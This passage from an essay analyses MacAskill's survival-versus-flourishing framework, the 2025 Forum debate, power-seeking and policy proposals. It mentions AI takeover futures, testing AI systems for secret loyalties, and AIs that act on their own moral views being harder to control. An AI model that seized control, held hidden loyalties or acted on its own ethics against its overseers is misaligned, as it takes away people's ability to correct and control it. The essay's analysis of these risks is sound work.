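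The ratio grows without limit as F falls toward zero and turns negative below it, so when F is close to zero we have to compare the gains directly. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* expects the future to be neutral on average, because people who can redesign themselves and their descendants may become very different from us. On that view, survival work has almost no long-run value, positive or negative.

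MacAskill suspects that creating good things is generally a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because tractable ways to reduce that suffering are hard to find. He adds that this difficulty has led many people who focus on such risks to conclude that they are clueless. But tractability is also the weakest part of his own case, so it seems odd to count it so much more heavily against preventing suffering than against creating good things.

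Large changes in the estimates do not always change priorities. When MacAskill raised his estimate of F from about 1% to 10%, the ratio of the gain from perfecting the future to the gain from securing survival fell from 396 to 36, assuming an 80% chance of survival. This was almost entirely because the gain from securing survival rose from 0.002 to 0.02; the gain from perfecting the future fell only from 0.79 to 0.72. A funder who thinks flourishing is a tenth as tractable as survival would choose flourishing on either estimate, but one who thinks it is a hundredth as tractable would switch from flourishing to survival.

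Both figures for flourishing include value that may be impossible to secure. As Shulman argued about fragile futures, if F is low because many things go wrong, fixing one of them might add very little. In that case, the total shortfall is a poor guide to what a realistic project could achieve.

### The 2025 debate

The Effective Altruism Forum held a public debate on this choice from March 17 to 23, 2025, a few months before *Better Futures* appeared. According to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, participants marked on a scale how far they agreed that, "on the margin", preventing our extinction is a better goal than improving the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant asking where the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two goals would do the most good.

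The organizers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image and gives no numerical tally. A vote among self-selected forum users is weak evidence about the right answer, and their reasons are more informative than the result.

Many who favored preventing extinction did so because they considered it more tractable. In Tremlett's thread, the user Buck wrote that improving good futures is probably more important but much less tractable. Nick Laing doubted that anyone can steer politics or economics decades ahead, and asked for examples of efforts from 20 years ago that still matter. Tremlett was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today.

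On the other side, several people worried that the future would be full of suffering, for instance if people treated digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Derek Shiller argued that few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user replied that nearly every political movement is trying to improve the future. Shiller answered that most of these movements assume the world will work much as it has for the past 50 years.

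The definition of "our" also caused confusion. It covered all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI. A world in which AI killed everyone and built its own civilization therefore didn't count as extinction, and most work on AI safety counted as improving the future. William Kiely disagreed with this definition so strongly that he ignored it when voting. MacAskill warned during the week that few people who understood the statement would agree with it.

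This choice of definition greatly affects the comparison. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, but total extinction accounts for only 1 percentage point of the 20% risk, and AI takeovers that leave nothing of value account for the rest. Under the debate's definition, preventing extinction gains only about 0.0008, and improving all other futures gains up to 0.91. The ratio rises from 36 to about 1,100, even though the forecast is the same.

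jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, objected to holding the debate at all. Few projects clearly serve only one of the two goals, and an argument about trading extinction off against a better future could alienate potential allies. This is a fair point about projects such as preventing an AI-assisted war, which would help with both. It is less convincing for projects such as rules on who may own other star systems.

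### Should people seek power for themselves?

Ozzie Gooen raised a different worry in the same thread, that if utilitarians secure another 5% of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less. A low F might seem to justify this kind of competition, because if nobody else will come to share your values, you could conclude that the best way to improve the future is to get as much power as possible.

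MacAskill and Moorhouse answer by comparing two worlds. In one, people's values don't converge even under good conditions. Suppose you have a billionth of all power in that world, and the future will achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. Seeking power throughout your life might increase your share a hundredfold. The future would then achieve a millionth of that value, a gain of about one part in a million.

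In the other world, a large share of humans, aliens and AIs would come to hold the same moral view. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10% there. Raising S by one part in 100,000 would gain 0.1 × 0.00001, also one part in a million. Raising F by slightly more than one part in a million would gain the same amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a person who spends a lifetime on either problem can gain more than this, and that people should therefore act mainly as if they live in the converging world.

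The comparison treats the two worlds as equally likely. If the world without convergence were ten times as likely, ordinary work would have to raise S by one part in 10,000 to match. The two gains are also measured on different scales, one based on your own preferences and the other on a widely shared moral view. MacAskill says he would care less about what happens in the world without convergence, but other people may not.

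MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the argument also doesn't apply to people who are already very powerful. Someone who could raise the value of the future from 0.1% to 1% of what it would be under their sole control would gain 0.9 percentage points. They would have to raise the chance of survival by nine percentage points to gain as much in the converging world. These are also the people whose pursuit of power could do the most damage.

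MacAskill has other arguments that do apply to them. Other people will resist someone trying to take power but may help someone trying to make everyone better off. People who gain power may also change their goals, surround themselves with flatterers, or find that they were never as selfless as they thought. He doesn't reject all attempts to gain influence, since the movements against slavery and for women's suffrage spent decades building theirs. But he prefers methods that work better when you are right, such as public argument, and methods that give power to others.

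### What people could do now

MacAskill proposes a long list of actions and expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful. The value of each action depends partly on why F is low.

To stop a small group from seizing power, governments could require AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. AI companies could test their systems for secret loyalties and limit who has access to the systems, even among senior executives. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company controls all of it.

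These measures are worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a small group takes control, after which the future would realize 5% of its attainable value. If other surviving futures would realize 10%, removing the risk raises F from 9% to 10%. If they would realize 40%, it raises F from 33% to 40%. Someone who expects most futures to be poor whoever is in charge has less reason to focus on preventing coups, unless they expect those who seize power to be cruel.

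AI developers could try to give their systems good values, as well as making them accept correction and limiting the harm they can do. People will probably rely on AI for advice, and an adviser with good character might steer a leader away from a selfish decision. Good values could also improve a future in which an AI takes over. MacAskill would like AIs to be uncertain about morality and motivated to find out what is good, since an AI that reasons decently about ethics can correct its own mistakes. He doubts that companies will build such AIs, because they want predictable and uncontroversial answers. Building them also involves a trade-off with safety, since an AI that acts on its own moral views may be harder to control.

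Better AI values could bring a large benefit in takeover futures, but that benefit is awkward to express in terms of S and F. Suppose S is 80%, F is 10%, and the other 20% of futures are AI takeovers worth nothing. If better AI values made those takeovers worth 2%, the expected value would rise from 8% to 8.4%, the same gain as raising S by four percentage points. But a future worth 2% counts as survival, so S would rise to 100% and F would fall to 8.4%, and anyone who looked only at F would think the outlook had worsened.

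Rules for space matter most on a linear view, where distant galaxies hold nearly all the attainable value. MacAskill suggests an agreement that no single country or company may use most of the Sun's energy or claim most of the reachable galaxies this century. New space laws could also require international approval for claims beyond the solar system. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now because hardly anyone takes the issue seriously. On a view with a low ceiling, distant galaxies add little, but the rules could still matter because a country that captured most of the Sun's energy could dominate the others without a war.

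Several of MacAskill's proposals would keep options open, such as giving major new laws and institutions an end date. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones years later, which made it easier for countries other than the United States to join. But rivals may spend heavily fighting over each renewal. As with lock-in generally, the case for waiting is strongest for people who think that making today's arrangements permanent would waste most of the future.

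Slowing the intelligence explosion would give people more time for all of these decisions. MacAskill suggests that the United States and China could agree to share the benefits, because when the benefits are huge, a guaranteed 80% of them is much better than an 80% chance of getting them all. Someone with a linear view would value the two equally so, as with other early deals, they would need another reason to agree, such as avoiding a dangerous race.

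Some plans that help humanity survive could make the future worse. A single international project to build superintelligence might be safer than a race, but it could also concentrate too much power. Suppose it would raise S from 80% to 85%. If F is 10%, the project does more good than harm as long as F stays above about 9.4%. If F is 50%, the limit is about 47%. Both limits are about 6% below F's starting value, so the decision depends on the proportion by which the project would lower F, not on whether F starts at 10% or 50%.
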